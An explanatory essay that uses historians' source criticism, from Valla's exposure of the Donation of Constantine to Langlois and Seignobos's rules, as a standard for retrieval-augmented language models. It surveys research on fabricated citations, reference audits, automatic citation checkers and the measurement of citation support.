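# Historical source criticism as a standard for retrieval-augmented language models

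## What do historians ask of a source, and where does a retrieval system face the same questions?

Source criticism is the historian's practice of judging a source's origin, genuineness, reliability and independence before relying on it. Historians need it because they cannot observe the past and must work from what other people left behind. *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), by Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, compares the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only through the report of a laboratory boy. A language model that answers questions from web pages is in a similar position. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and the model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The answer can hardly be better than the documents, yet *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated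 Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) points out that researchers do not typically expect such a model to distrust them.

Historians divide source criticism into two parts. In external criticism, they ask who made a document, when and where, and whether it is genuine. In internal criticism, they ask what a genuine document means and how far its author was able to know the truth and willing to tell it. A genuine letter can pass external criticism and still fail internal criticism because it is full of lies.

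### Valla, Ranke and the manuals

The best-known early case is the Donation of Constantine. In it, the emperor Constantine describes how Sylvester, bishop of Rome from 314 to 336, baptised him and cured his leprosy, and he grants Sylvester and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost all readers accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it to support their claims. In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery. Much of his case rested on its wording. The emperor consults his "satraps", and Valla could recall no Roman official with that title. The emperor also places Constantinople among the great sees of the Church, although in a later passage he is still planning to build the city.

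Christopher Coleman, who translated Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* in 1922, writes in his introduction that Nicholas of Cusa had made part of the same argument about seven years earlier, and made it better. But Valla was more thorough, and he was the first to make effective use of changes in the meaning of words. He also had a stake in the dispute, as secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, whose territorial claims in Italy had set him against Pope Eugenius IV. *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* (Renna, 2014) lists the purposes that scholars have since found in the treatise, including a defence of Alfonso, a satire on the clergy and an exercise in rhetoric. None of this weakens the case against the Donation, because Valla gave reasons that a reader could check without trusting him.

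Leopold Ranke, a young schoolteacher in Frankfurt an der Oder, applied the same suspicion to respected historians. His first book, published in 1824, had an appendix on the writers everyone relied on for the history of early modern Europe. *Leopold Von Ranke (1795–1886)* (Eskildsen, 2019) describes how he examined the work of one of them, the Florentine statesman Francesco Guicciardini. Ranke began with Guicciardini's life and ambitions, then separated what Guicciardini had witnessed from what he had borrowed. Guicciardini's narrative starts in 1492, when he was ten, so the early chapters could not be eyewitness testimony. Ranke then compared the borrowed parts with their originals to see how faithfully Guicciardini had copied them. He found that some of the speeches were inaccurate versions of older texts and others were invented.

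Many accounts date scientific history from this appendix, but Braw (2010) finds anomalies in that story in *Original Knowledge and True Enlightenment*. Later in the century, manuals by Ernst Bernheim (1889) and by Langlois and Seignobos turned the practice into rules that a student could learn. Journalists in the Nordic countries now also commonly use the method to check their sources, according to OsloMet's *Theoretical Foundations of Digital Source Criticism*.

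### The working questions

Lecture slides in Lund University's *Källkritik* (Swedish for source criticism) give four criteria: time, dependence, authenticity and tendency. In practice, historians expand these into a longer series of questions, starting with whether the document is genuine.

A name on a document creates only a presumption that the named person wrote it. Langlois and Seignobos recall the forger Vrain-Lucas, who offered a credulous collector signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene. Their tests start with the document itself. A poem in an eleventh-century hand cannot be by Saint Bonaventura, who was born in 1221. Forgers use modern words by mistake and get the set phrases of official papers wrong. Outside evidence, or the lack of it, also counts. A historian has good reason to doubt an early medieval charter that nobody quoted before the seventeenth century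 and that only one scholar, a known fraud, ever saw. A document may also be genuine in part, since copyists added sentences of their own and later writers continued a chronicle without marking where they began. Scholars can also be too suspicious. One French Jesuit, Père Hardouin, ascribed the works of Vergil and Horace to medieval monks, and others have condemned genuine documents as spurious.

The same internal evidence helps establish who made a document and when. According to the manual, a text was written after the latest event its author shows knowledge of and before the next event he would have mentioned had he known of it. For the Donation, scholars have relied more on language. Coleman reports that its vocabulary matches Italian documents of the eighth century, especially the usage of the papal writing office under Stephen II (752–757) and Paul I (757–767). The word "satraps", which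 Valla mocked, is one of the clues, and one passage closely resembles part of a letter Paul wrote in 757. The earliest known manuscript belongs to a collection with documents from the last years of the eighth century. Coleman concludes that the Donation was most probably written during Paul's reign, while Renna gives a wider range, from about 757 to 800.

Historians next consider the author's distance from the event. They ask whether he could see or hear what he describes, whether he understood it, and when he wrote it down. Langlois and Seignobos call the time of writing the most important point, and they tell students to treat memoirs composed years afterwards as second-hand documents. Most statements in most other documents are second-hand too. A general who describes his own battle is largely repeating what his officers told him. The historian then has to ask about the officers, and about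 whoever informed them, until he finds someone who observed the event or, more often, can trace the account no further.

Historians use the word tendency for the slant that an author's interests, position or purpose give a source. According to the OsloMet handbook, every source has some tendency, however reliable it seems. Langlois and Seignobos list the usual motives for departing from the truth: practical gain, the demands of an official form, sympathy or hatred, vanity, the wish to please an audience, and the wish to tell a better story. The interest that matters is the one the author thought he had, which the reader may not share. Charles IX of France, for example, falsely boasted of having organised the Massacre of St. Bartholomew. Tone is no guide to truthfulness, since a practised liar lies with more conviction than a hesitant man tells the truth. Precise detail is no proof either,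 since an author with imagination or nerve can invent it.

Langlois and Seignobos's manual is stricter than Ranke in requiring a separate verdict on each statement. When Ranke found that Guicciardini had invented speeches, he concluded that Guicciardini himself no longer deserved trust. Langlois and Seignobos object to dividing authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy. In a record of a sale, they would examine the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price one at a time. They also warn against the word "authentic", because it refers only to a document's origin and not to the truth of its contents.

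The remaining question is whether a witness is independent of the others. Two sources are independent on a point if neither drew on the other and they did not share an informant. If three chroniclers report an event and two of them copied the third, the historian has one report. Shared mistakes reveal copying. So does excessive agreement, because two people who watched the same event will not pick the same details and tell them in the same order. According to the manual, agreement on a few points between accounts that otherwise differ is therefore stronger evidence than a perfect match. When it is unclear whether one source depends on another, a historian should not assume independence. Only agreement between independent sources counts as corroboration, and how much it adds is a matter of probability.

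Source criticism yields estimates of how far each statement in a document can be trusted. In Langlois and Seignobos's scheme, the historian divides a document into statements and labels each one, from worthless through suspect to very probably true. If the only authority for a fact is one author, such as Thucydides, the historian may write only that Thucydides reports it.

### What archivists add

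For archivists, the central idea is provenance, a document's origin and the chain of hands it has passed through. A glossary of the Society of American Archivists divides the principle into two duties, keeping records of different origins apart and leaving them in the order in which their creators made and kept them. A letter in a minister's file sits between the letter it answers and the reply it received, and its place in the file is evidence about how and when it came to exist. Anyone who pulls documents out of several collections to make a new one risks losing that evidence, as the New York Public Library explains in its guidance to archivists. According to *An Archival Glossary for the Millennium* (1999), historians can draw inferences from the filing itself if the collection passed through a continuous chain of custody and nobody rearranged it, added to it wrongly or removed documents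 from it.

According to the Society of American Archivists, French archivists once rearranged records by subject, following what they called the principle of pertinence. This makes material on a topic easy to find but loses its context. Both parts of the alternative, the principle of provenance, are harder to apply to digital records because a file's order, ownership and origin can all be ambiguous, as the New York Public Library's *Original Order* acknowledges.

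### Primary and secondary sources

Historians call a source primary if it comes from the events or period under study, and secondary if a later author wrote it by interpreting primary sources. Myrdal (2016), in *On Source Criticism in World History*, adds a tertiary layer for works that rest mainly on secondary literature, such as national surveys and specialised encyclopaedias, and argues that historians should also treat other scholars as sources to criticise. Scientists and librarians often use the words differently. Copenhagen University Library's *Source Criticism* defines a primary source as one with new, previously unpublished information, such as an original research article. Renna's article on Valla would be secondary to a historian but primary by the library's definition, so instructing a model to "prefer primary sources" is ambiguous.

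A document's worth depends on the question being asked, so neither label settles it. The Donation is useless as evidence of what Constantine gave to Sylvester, but it is excellent evidence of what people at the papal court wanted in the eighth century. Coleman reads it as an attempt to give documentary authority to a transfer of imperial power in Italy, from the emperor in Constantinople to the pope, that had already happened. Similarly, Ranke learned little about Italy from Guicciardini's borrowed chapters, but a good deal about Guicciardini.

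### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Without retrieval, a language model answers from parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training. Training adjusts the model's weights using a very large number of texts, without recording which text contributed what. Langlois and Seignobos knew historians who worked from memory, and found their quotations and references mostly inexact. They prescribed copying each extract onto its own loose slip of paper, with the most precise note possible of where it came from. RAG does something similar for a language model by supplying each passage with an address. As Schlichtkrull observes, the user must still work out whether the source at that address deserves trust.

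Suppose a user asks for the date of the Donation of Constantine, and five web pages are relevant. The pages by Coleman and Renna are real, and the other three are invented for this example.

- Coleman's introduction of 1922, with its case for 757–767.
- Renna's article of 2014, with the range 757–800.
- A bare English translation of the Donation, which someone has posted without commentary.
- An unsigned encyclopaedia entry, whose writer took 757–767 from Coleman and did not credit him.
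- A travel blog about Rome, whose owner took the date from the encyclopaedia.

At the query stage, the system turns the user's question into one or more searches, either by passing on the user's words or by having a model rewrite them. A user who asks what year Constantine signed the Donation, a forgery, puts the forger's claim into the search. Langlois and Seignobos likewise warned that every question put to a witness suggests its own answer, or at least the answer's form. A historian would also decide at this point what sort of source could settle the matter, in this case manuscripts and studies of papal Latin, but a basic system does not include that step.

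**Search.** In a common arrangement, the operator has already cut every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and a program has converted each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts the query in the same way and compares the two. A standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

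where q is the query's vector, d is the passage's vector, the numerator is their dot product and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts are in subject and wording. The formula has no term for the author, the date of composition or the chain of custody, so whether a document is genuine and who made it can affect the result only by accident. A passage in which Constantine hands over Italy is very much about the Donation of Constantine, and may score as well as Coleman's discussion of it.

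Splitting documents into passages makes the problem worse because, as archivists recognize, it separates text from its context. If the only warning that a text is forged is in a heading, the passages below it can be retrieved without that warning. Like the French principle of pertinence, retrieval by similarity groups material from many creators by subject. A system can store the author, date and publisher with each passage, but the designer has to choose to do so, and the later steps have to use them.

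**Ranking** puts the candidates in order. Often a second model processes the query and each passage together and scores the pair again, usually for relevance. Web search engines add other signals, such as links from other sites, which serve as a rough substitute for reputation. A historian would weigh the author's competence, closeness to the evidence and purpose at this step. The travel blog may have more links than a scholar's introduction from 1922, but links don't measure an author's knowledge of eighth-century Latin. Schlichtkrull notes that users who lack other evidence often rely on search rank to decide what to trust, so the order affects people as well as software.

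**Selection.** A model can take in only so much text, and every passage costs money to process, so the system keeps only the top few. Suppose it keeps Coleman, the encyclopaedia and the blog. All three give 757–767, but they all rest on one man's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the dissenting range is left out. Some systems remove duplicates, usually by comparing wording, which catches a pasted paragraph more easily than a paraphrase. Systems mostly don't check whether sources are independent, a question on which historians spend much effort.

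**Writing.** The system places the selected passages and the question in a prompt, and the model generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, influenced by both the prompt and its parametric memory. Any internal criticism has to happen at this stage. If all five pages reach the model, it has three dates to reconcile: the fourth century, which the translation implies, Coleman's 757–767, and Renna's 757–800. Langlois and Seignobos rule out averaging conflicting statements. If one witness says two and two make four and another says they make five, the answer is not four and a half. They would first check whether the statements conflict, and the two modern dates do not, because Coleman gives the most likely reign and Renna gives outer limits that include it. The fourth-century date is wrong because the document is a forgery.

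A capable model may well draw these distinctions, especially for a forgery this famous, because its parametric memory probably includes the story. It would have much less to go on with an obscure charter. In either case, the basic procedure does not require the comparison or leave a record of it. A summary can also easily omit a "most probable" that appears in the source.

**Citing.** The model, or a separate program, links sentences in the answer to pages that contain their claims. A historian also wants to know who supplied the information, because that person is the true author of a second-hand statement. A link to the travel blog would be accurate, since the blog does give the date, but it would leave the reader two steps away from Coleman. For the Donation's language, Coleman in turn cites a study that the German historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst published in 1889 and 1890.

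A historian with the same five pages might answer that the Donation is a forgery from the second half of the eighth century, that Coleman, drawing largely on Scheffer-Boichorst's work on its language, thought 757–767 most likely, and that Renna allows a date as late as about 800. The historian would leave out the encyclopaedia entry and the blog, and would use the translation only to show what the forger wrote.

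## Do the sources that models cite exist?

Citation fabrication means citing a work, record or web address that does not exist. The first question in source criticism is whether the source exists, because readers cannot judge the author, date or honesty of a document that was never written. Unlike a forgery, which readers can examine as Valla examined the Donation of Constantine word by word, a fabricated citation gives them only the reference itself to examine.

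### How a model invents a reference

A model without search cannot look up a reference, so it writes one as it writes any other text, by favouring words that are likely to come next. References suit this process because they follow a rigid pattern of authors, title, journal and year. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fills the pattern with pieces that often occur together in a field, such as a prominent author, a leading conference and some technical vocabulary. The combination may be false even when every piece is real. *GhostCite* reports that a 2025 paper from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, cited a nonexistent article called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the Journal of Software Engineering.

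The most likely continuation is usually correct for a famous work, which appears in thousands of training texts, but much less often for a recent or obscure one. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the invented share rose from about 28% of references dated 2000 to almost 99% of those dated 2025. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models, and all of them invented references more often when prompted for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. It invented 6% of its references on major depression and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature.

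Whether models cite sources depends partly on the prompt. When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Langlois and Seignobos's warning about suggestive questions applies to a prompt like Linardon's, which required at least 20 references.

### Chatbots without search

In the best known of the early studies that Linardon summarises, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Linardon found that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references, or 20%, in June 2025. He counted a reference as fabricated only if no real publication closely matched its title and authors, after searches of Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat and finally of the journal issue itself. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) brought the paper to a wider public under a headline that the paper does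 not support, "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time".

Another 64 references pointed to real works but had at least one detail wrong, most often the DOI (digital object identifier, the permanent code publishers register for an article). The other 77 were fully correct. So more than half the references were faulty, but only a fifth were invented. The list of key points in the Tech.co article wrongly reports "errors on 141" references. In fact, 141 is the number that pointed to real works, and 64 of those had errors.

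Later studies covered more models and found very different rates of invented references. Naser found that GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%. Xu and colleagues found rates from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 51%. The studies used different prompts and matching rules, so their figures do not form a single ranking.

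Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurement of models without search in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers, asked the models to supply it, and searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models gave. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses were invented references. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and 32% of their responses were correct in title, identifier, journal, year and authors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most fully correct responses, at 54.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%.

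Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2% of all responses, largely because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, its rate was 21%. Declining is right when a model does not know, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that did so with any frequency.

In 50 of the passages, the original reference was itself a published fabrication. The models rarely reproduced these references and generally made up different ones, which suggests that they were generating new references rather than repeating bad entries from their training data. When a model cited a real paper, it usually got the journal and year right, but it got the full author list right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented.

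### What search changes

Search gives a model real titles and addresses to copy. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) acknowledge in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that a system could not invent an address if it could cite only documents it had fetched from a known collection. Commercial products may not impose that limit, and without it a model can still write an address from parametric memory or blend several it has seen into a new one.

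Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses in reports by ten systems with search, including two deep-research products, which search repeatedly and write long reports. If an address did not open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed an address with no archived copy as invented, and one with a copy as a real page that had since gone offline.

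| System | Apparently invented | Real page, now offline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 8.7% | 0.0% |
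| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The four GPT models in the table never cited a page that had disappeared. A system that copies addresses from an ageing search index should sometimes cite one, so these models' bad addresses probably did not come from search results. Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep-research agents invent addresses more often than ordinary search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But that average depends heavily on Google's agent, which cited 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than most of the ordinary search models.

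These are all models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers tested somewhat newer ones on a second set of questions, and 8.5% of addresses from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, for whatever reason. Theology had the highest failure rate of the 32 fields, at 11.4%, and business the lowest, at 5.4%. Rao and colleagues regard their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the Wayback Machine has gaps, and a real page it never saved would count as invented once it went offline.

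A model with search can also find the right work and describe it wrongly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference to each. The models searched in 97% of cases, yet only 51% of the references were correct in every field. The models invented under 2% of fields and left details out much more often. Some errors came from mixing up records, such as giving *Physical Review A* instead of *Physical Review Letters*. Accuracy fell from 93% of fields for highly cited papers to 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, so the models were evidently still relying on parametric memory while they searched.

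Sometimes a citation error is already in the published literature. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite an article on the AugMix technique under a title it never had. They traced the wrong title to the citation button on OpenReview, the site that hosts the article, and they think authors may also have copied it from one another. A retrieval system that fetched any of those papers could reproduce the wrong title by copying the citation exactly.

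There is little direct evidence of how much search helps. Xu and colleagues turned it on for some of their tests and saw no consistent improvement, but they reached the models through an intermediary that may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. The rates of invention in the table are well below most of those for models without search, but they are for web addresses, while the rates without search are for scholarly references.

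### An audit of 111 million references

Laboratory rates cannot show how many invented references remain in finished work, since authors may catch them first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for them among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), which are preprint archives where authors post work before or without peer review. The researchers also included a random tenth of the papers in PubMed Central, a collection of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

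The researchers checked only whether a work with the cited title existed. A program compared each title with an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. GPT-4o-mini then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as news stories, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remainder in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

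Some references had always failed such tests, because of garbled formatting or works that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as an invention. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they took that level as the ordinary error rate. In simplified form,

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before late 2022.

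Zhao and colleagues estimated the difference with a regression. By August 2025, it had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically.

In August 2025, the four collections together gained about 12,700 invented references. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932. This figure is an estimated excess, not a count of individually identified references.

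This estimate may well be too low, because a real title with invented co-authors counts as a match, and an invented title that several papers have copied can too. It would be too high if ordinary matching failures had increased after 2022, for example because authors began citing more works that databases do not cover. However, the invented share is higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more such signs. This makes language models the most likely main cause.

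The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose more, by 2 points. Among fields, the social sciences and computer science had the highest rates.

Solo authors and small teams cited invented works more often than large teams did. On arXiv, last authors whose papers cited invented works had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors of comparable papers. On SSRN, about half had published nothing before. Many names in the invented references match no known researcher, but those that do tend to belong to people with more publications and citations than the researchers named in comparable real references.

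Editors and moderators catch few of these references. The share of invented references reached 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, more than four times the share in accepted ones. But an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through moderation, which does not include a systematic check of reference lists. Peer review caught an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates of invented references, and those in the bottom tenth had higher rates, but impact made no consistent difference among the journals in between.

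Xu and colleagues confirmed cases individually and reached a compatible result. Among 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and computer security conferences, 1.61% of those from 2025 had at least one invalid reference, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. They counted garbled references to real works as well as untraceable ones.

### Records that archives never held

Archivists deal with the same problem when readers ask for documents that a chatbot has described. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates about 15% of the emailed reference questions it receives, and some of these questions cite published works or primary sources that do not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs one of the world's most used research archives. Its *Important notice*, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, warns that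 chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

According to the ICRC, generative tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. This is a fairly accurate description of most of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested, but it is too strong for some newer models, since Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to answer in those tests.

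An invented journal article is fairly easy to disprove because its citation places it in a public, numbered series. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a paper called "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems. They checked the complete proceedings and confirmed that there was no such paper. This test is seldom possible for an unpublished record, because it usually exists in a single copy and has no DOI, and the catalogue may describe only the box or series that contains it. An archivist who finds nothing must still consider whether the reader's reference is incomplete, another institution has the document, or it is in a file that nobody has described in detail.

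The ICRC advises readers to look into the administrative history of a doubtful reference, which means asking which office would have created the record, whether that office existed at the time and how it numbered its files. Archivists use provenance to interpret documents they have, and it can also help them decide whether a document could ever have existed. This takes far longer than searching an index for a title, and it may show only whether the document probably existed. Because readers may suspect a cover-up in the meantime, the ICRC felt it necessary to state that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information.

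### What automatic checkers catch and miss

Software can do much of the checking for published works. Demand for it grew after the company GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in 53 of them. Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, then automatically screened its 2026 submissions. It rejected papers confirmed to contain invented citations but also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

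Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, used 2,526 real and faulty references to measure how often checkers miss faulty references and how often they flag real ones. The faults ranged from dead DOIs to realistic but fictitious papers. Testing whether the DOI works caught 22% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7, judging from parametric memory alone, caught 91% but flagged 15% of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught 91% but flagged 70% of the real ones. Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

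The best results came from a two-step method in which a rule-based program called bibtex-updater first compares the reference with databases, and a language model then judges only the uncertain cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they present these results as an upper bound.

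False alarms matter so much because inventions are rare. If p is the share of references that are invented, d the share of inventions that a checker catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

At the audit's rate for arXiv, 0.39%, a batch of 10,000 references would contain 39 invented ones. At the rates above, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 1,530 real references, so roughly one flag in 44 would be correct. The two-step checker would catch nearly all 39 and wrongly flag about 370, so one flag in 11 would be correct. Someone has to check every flag. When Xu and colleagues ran their own checker on conference papers, 16 assistants spent about a month reviewing 2,530 flagged references, and just over half turned out to be valid.

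There is also no agreement on what a checker should flag. A citation that lists a real paper under the wrong conference contains an error, but not everyone would call the citation invented. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changes which checker ranks first.

Web addresses are easier to test. Rao and colleagues let three models check their own citations with urlhealth, a short program that tries each address and looks it up in the Wayback Machine. The share of addresses that failed the check fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because sites block automated visitors or charge for access. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or merely blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept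 proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

Copying bibliographic details from a database record works better than having a model write them. Rao and Callison-Burch fetched database entries with clibib and had the models revise their references to match, which raised the share of fully correct references from 51% to 78%. None of these tools can establish whether a real source supports the claim attached to it, or whether the document is genuine.

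Citation checkers also depend on the databases they consult. A checker may flag a real but obscure work because the database omits it, or pass an invented work because the database includes it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear there only because papers cite them. Counting such an entry as proof that a work exists is the same mistake as a historian treating three chronicles copied from one another as independent sources.

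## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

A model may cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. A cited passage supports a claim if someone reading only that passage would agree that it makes the claim. Historians check this by turning to the page cited in the footnote. AI researchers have automated this check and run it on many thousands of sentences.

### "According to the source"

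Many of these tests are based on the definition of "attributable to identified sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence s is attributable to P, the passage or passages offered as its source, if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s" with a level of confidence chosen by the tester.

Their main example is a paragraph about the musician George Harrison, which says that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though the paragraph doesn't state it. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested as it stands because nobody can tell who "he" is. The grader first has to restore the sentence's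 full meaning from the surrounding conversation.

It is not always clear how much a reader may add to what a source says. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films, and a sentence that gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. To accept that the source supports the sentence, a reader must sum the times, know that the three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

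A sentence can meet this definition and still be false, because the source may contain the same error. A true sentence doesn't meet it if the source leaves that information out.

### Recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an automatic test called ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three existing collections and cut Wikipedia and a large body of web pages into passages of 100 words. A system had to find relevant passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each sentence. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and produces two scores:

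citation recall = statements that their cited passages jointly support / all statements

citation precision = citations that belong to a supported statement and are not irrelevant / all citations

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it. A second source that repeats the first does not lower the score, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

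Suppose a model answers a question about the Donation of Constantine with four statements and five citations:

- "The Donation is a forgery." It cites Coleman.
- "It most probably dates from 757–767." It cites Coleman and the bare translation.
- "Some scholars see Valla's treatise as a defence of King Alfonso." It cites Renna.
- "The forger had finished by 767." It cites Renna.

The cited sources support the first three statements but not the fourth, because Renna's range runs to about 800. Recall is therefore 3/4. The citation to the translation is irrelevant, because the translation doesn't date the forgery and Coleman supports the second statement without it. The citation to Renna for the fourth statement fails because that statement is unsupported. Three of the five citations are good, so precision is 3/5.

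In 2023, models' citations supported their answers much better on some kinds of question than on others. Given five passages, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions, 51.1% on explanatory questions and 20.5% on questions whose answer was a list. Gao and colleagues also had it answer from memory, without the passages, and then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. On the explanatory questions, this gave better answers but worse citations. The answers covered 18.6% of the points in the reference answers, up from 12.0%, while recall fell to 15.5%.

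### How machines grade citations

Gao and colleagues used an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. Given the combined cited passages and the statement, it returns 1 if the passages imply the statement and 0 otherwise. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes two later proposals, one to replace the entailment model with an LLM judge, a language model used for grading, and one to split sentences into single claims before grading. If a passage supports only one of two claims in a sentence, the whole sentence fails under ALCE's rule, but the supported claim passes after splitting.

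The judge's instructions also affect the result. In *InsightRAG* (2026), the judge labels each claim as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported, and "partially supported" includes claims that overstate the source. The published support rate counts full and partial support alike, so exaggerated claims raise it. *CompareDR* (2026) is stricter. Its judge decides separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. It may not accept a citation because other sources support the claim.

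Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can look high by chance, especially if most claims pass, so many of them report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

ALCE's entailment model agreed with human graders on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements (kappa 0.698 and 0.525). Precision is harder partly because the model cannot detect partial support, which the human graders accepted.

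Later graders have done about as well. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. That comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one doctor's. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker for legal answers flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and the annotators questioned 80.2% of the claims it flagged. But both annotators were collaborators on the project, and they saw only the claims the checker had extracted, so they could not notice any it had dropped.

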